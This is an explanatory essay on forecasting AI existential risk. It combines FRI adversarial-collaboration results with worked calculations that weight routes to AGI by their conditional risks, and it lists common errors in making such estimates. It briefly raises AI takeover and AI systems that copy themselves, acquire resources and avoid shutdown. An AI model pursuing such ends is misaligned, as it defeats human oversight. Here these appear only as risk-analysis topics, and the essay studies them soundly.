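The study defined an existential catastrophe very strictly, as either human extinction or at least a million years in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A permanent AI takeover that kept eight billion people alive and well fed would not count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* complained that the focus on extinction was confusing. The reader thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome, and otherwise agreed with the concerned group.

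The researchers also asked about a wider set of outcomes: extinction, the death of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one of these happens because of AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

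(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because each is the median answer to a separate question.)

The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over a thousand years. So an argument between "0.12%" and "40%" could be partly about what counts as a catastrophe and which century it happens in. The concerned group's median date for AI taking over from people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

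This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't measure what experts in general believe. Its forecasts also predate today's AI agents. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a page from the You On AI Field Guide, reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then happened. That is a reason to trust their predicted dates less, but it is weaker evidence against their view that powerful AI will probably be safe.

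New evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. The best question the participants found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

### A worked estimate for 2100

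Suppose four people estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. They agree about how dangerous each path is and disagree only about how likely each one is. The numbers here are illustrative.

| First AGI by 2100 | Conditional risk | Defender of language models | Critic of language models | Critic of deep learning who expects no AGI | Critic of deep learning who expects another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
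| Language model | 10% | 70% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Other deep learning | 15% | 20% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Outside deep learning | 10% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| None | 1% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 5% |

Other deep learning gets a slightly higher risk than language models because it may learn less from human text. AI outside deep learning includes designs for which we have almost no alignment evidence, but also digital copies of human brains, which might keep human values. The 1% for no AGI covers catastrophes that weaker AI could cause, through misuse or in other ways.

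The critic of language models gets

0.05 × 10% + 0.80 × 15% + 0.05 × 10% + 0.10 × 1% = 13.1%

The same sum gives the defender of language models an estimate of 10.6%. The critic's estimate is higher, although they agree about how dangerous each path is. This is because the critic assigns language models 65 percentage points less probability than the defender does, and puts nearly all of the difference on a slightly more dangerous path.

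The critic's estimate depends heavily on their forecast of what comes next. If the critic thinks LeCun or somebody else will make the successor safe, and gives it a 2% conditional risk, the total falls to 2.7%. If the critic agrees with Byrnes and uses 90%, the total rises to 73.1%.

| View | Total risk by 2100 | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Defender of language models | 10.6% | Danger of language-model AGI |
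| Critic of language models, successor somewhat more dangerous (15%) | 13.1% | Danger of the successor |
| Critic of language models, safe successor (2%) | 2.7% | Danger of the successor |
| Critic of language models, very dangerous successor (90%) | 73.1% | Danger of the successor |
| Critic of deep learning, no AGI this century | 3.0% | The 80% weight on no AGI |
| Critic of deep learning, another route to AGI | 9.7% | Danger of AI outside deep learning |

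Only two of these views produce a much lower estimate than the defender's. One combines doubt about language models with confidence that their successor will be safe, and the other combines doubt about deep learning with confidence that nothing else will produce AGI by 2100. In both cases, the second belief accounts for most of the reduction.

If the critic and the defender of language models agree on a risk r for other deep learning, the defender's total is 7.55% + 0.2r and the critic's is 1.1% + 0.8r. The critic's total is lower only if r is below 10.75%, which is just above the 10% risk that both assign to language models.

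A 2% conditional risk is also hard to justify, because that figure requires all three conditions for a safe successor to be certain. With 90% confidence in each, the conditional risk calculated earlier was about 7%, which would give the critic a total of 6.7%. This is lower than the defender's 10.6%, but well above 2.7%.

The critic of deep learning who expects no AGI has to defend the 80%. In the 2023 study, even the skeptics gave only about a 10% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by 2100. The LEAP experts, using a more demanding definition, gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. They could all be wrong, but the critic needs an argument that covers every route to AGI over the next 74 years. A proof that gradient descent can't produce AGI would not be enough, because the critic who expects AGI by another route could accept it and still arrive at 9.7%.

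This critic's total of 9.7% is slightly below the defender's estimate only because the conditional risk for AI outside deep learning is 10% in the table. If that risk were 15%, the critic's total would be 14.2%.

The total risk can't be lower than the smallest conditional risk, because it is an average of the conditional risks, with weights that add up to 100%. Anyone who accepts a 1% risk without AGI and thinks AGI would be at least that dangerous can't get a total below 1%, whatever they believe about language models.

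### How much each number matters

Two short rules show what happens when one input changes. If a path's conditional risk changes, the total changes by

weight of the path × change in its risk

If some probability moves from one path to another, the total changes by

probability moved × (risk of the new path − risk of the old path)

For example, moving ten percentage points of probability from language models to other deep learning raises the estimate by 0.10 × (15% − 10%), or half a percentage point. Moving them to "no AGI" instead lowers it by 0.9 points. Both effects are small, though either move would be a major shift in someone's view of AI.

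The next table varies two of the numbers used by the critic of language models. Any weight the critic removes from other deep learning goes to "no AGI".

| Weight on other deep learning | Total if its risk is 2% | Total if its risk is 15% | Total if its risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 55.3% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 73.1% |

Doubling the successor's weight from 40% to 80% never quite doubles the total risk, while going from the safest successor to the most dangerous multiplies it by 16 to 27. This is partly because informed people disagree by a much larger factor about the conditional risk than about the weight. A critic of language models could therefore spend years working out whether their successor has a 60% or an 80% chance of arriving first, and learn less about the total risk than from a good argument about how the successor's goals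 would form.

Most people won't be certain about the successor. Suppose the critic gives a 20% chance that it will be safe, with a risk of 2%, a 70% chance that 15% is about right, and a 10% chance that Byrnes is right about 90%. The conditional risk is then

0.2 × 2% + 0.7 × 15% + 0.1 × 90% = 19.9%

and the total is 17.0%. Almost half of the 19.9% comes from the one-in-ten chance that Byrnes is right. A critic who finds Byrnes unconvincing should therefore still decide whether "unconvincing" means a 10% chance or a 1% chance.

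The weights also depend on the date. The middle estimate for 2040 was a 30% chance that the first AGI is a language model, a 20% chance that it is something else, and a 50% chance of no AGI by then. If 16 of those 20 percentage points go to other deep learning and 4 to AI outside deep learning, the conditional risks in the table give a total risk of about 6%. That is probably a little high, since AGI built in 2038 might not cause a catastrophe until after 2040.

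### Five common errors

**An estimate can leave out what would replace language models.** Suppose the defender of language models becomes convinced that they are a dead end, cuts their weight from 70% to 5% and moves the other 65 points to "no AGI". The total risk falls from 10.6% to 4.7%. If the 65 points go to other deep learning instead, the total rises to 13.8%. An estimate has this problem if the weights don't add up to 100%, or if "no AGI" has grown without any argument about other kinds of AI.

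People who worry about AI also make a version of this mistake. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that many safety researchers, when asked directly, agree that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. These researchers give some probability to a successor to language models, but they assign it the same risk of catastrophe they would assign to a language model.

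The critic of language models has already put 10% on "no AGI by 2100", partly because AGI may take a long time. If the critic then halves the total from 13.1% to 6.6% because "all this is decades away", they count the delay twice. A late arrival can also lower the conditional risk, but only for a separate reason, such as better preparation or too little time left for a catastrophe before 2100. Someone may be making this mistake if they use the same fact, such as slow progress in robotics, to reduce two different numbers.

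**Ignoring misuse before AGI** sets the risk on the "no AGI" path to zero. This barely changes the total for the defender of language models, who gives that path only a 5% probability. For the critic of deep learning who expects no AGI, it lowers the total from 3.0% to 2.2%, assuming a 1% risk without AGI. If that risk were 5%, the total would fall from about 6% to 2.2%. People who are most confident that AGI is far away therefore have the most reason to think carefully about what weaker AI could do.

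The skeptical forecasters did take misuse seriously. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. Both groups gave extinction through misuse a lower chance, 0.03% for the skeptics and 0.5% for the concerned group.

The danger from AGI may depend on when it arrives, so treating the two as independent could distort the combined estimate. Barrett and Baum noted that building a seed AI earlier could make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would also leave less time to design it safely. One concerned forecaster in the 2023 study put the risk at 35% and added ten points for shorter timelines. Byrnes thinks AGI could survive without people almost as soon as it exists, and finds this much more plausible if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs. A later arrival would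 leave more time to build those chips.

This matters most when somebody changes their mind about dates. Suppose the critic's 80% for other deep learning consists of 40% before 2050, with a risk of 20%, and 40% after 2050, with a risk of 10%. The average risk is 15%, so the total is still 13.1%. The critic then decides that the successor can't arrive before 2050 and moves the whole 80% to the later period. Leaving the risk at 15% would keep the total at 13.1%, but it should fall to 9.1%. If the two risks were swapped, so that the later period was more dangerous, the total should rise to 17.1%. Anyone who changes a date by decades and leaves the conditional risk alone should explain why the two effects cancel out.

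Multiplying many uncertain probabilities can produce a very small estimate that is much less reliable than it looks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the arrival of AGI into a series of necessary steps, gives each a probability between 16% and 95% assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplies these to get 0.4%. Ten steps at 58% each also give about 0.4%. Few people can tell 58% from 68% when they forecast a new technology, yet ten steps at 68% give 2.1%, which is five times as high.

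Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps is also correct only if every step is necessary. If AGI could arrive without one of them, the estimate has to add the probability of that route. Carlsmith's six premises have the same structure, so they need the same check.

The 0.4% is also far too narrow an estimate to cover every path that involves AGI in a sum over paths. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and explicitly set a higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI", but AI that outperforms people at a high price could still be dangerous.

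These problems are a reason to round the results, but not to give up on numbers. Ezra Karger, who worked on the forecasting study, pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. Suppose a critic of language models gives other deep learning a weight between 60% and 80% and a risk between 5% and 30%, and moves any remaining weight to "no AGI". The critic's total is then between about 4% and 25%, a range that reflects the uncertainty in these inputs better than the single figure of 13.1%.
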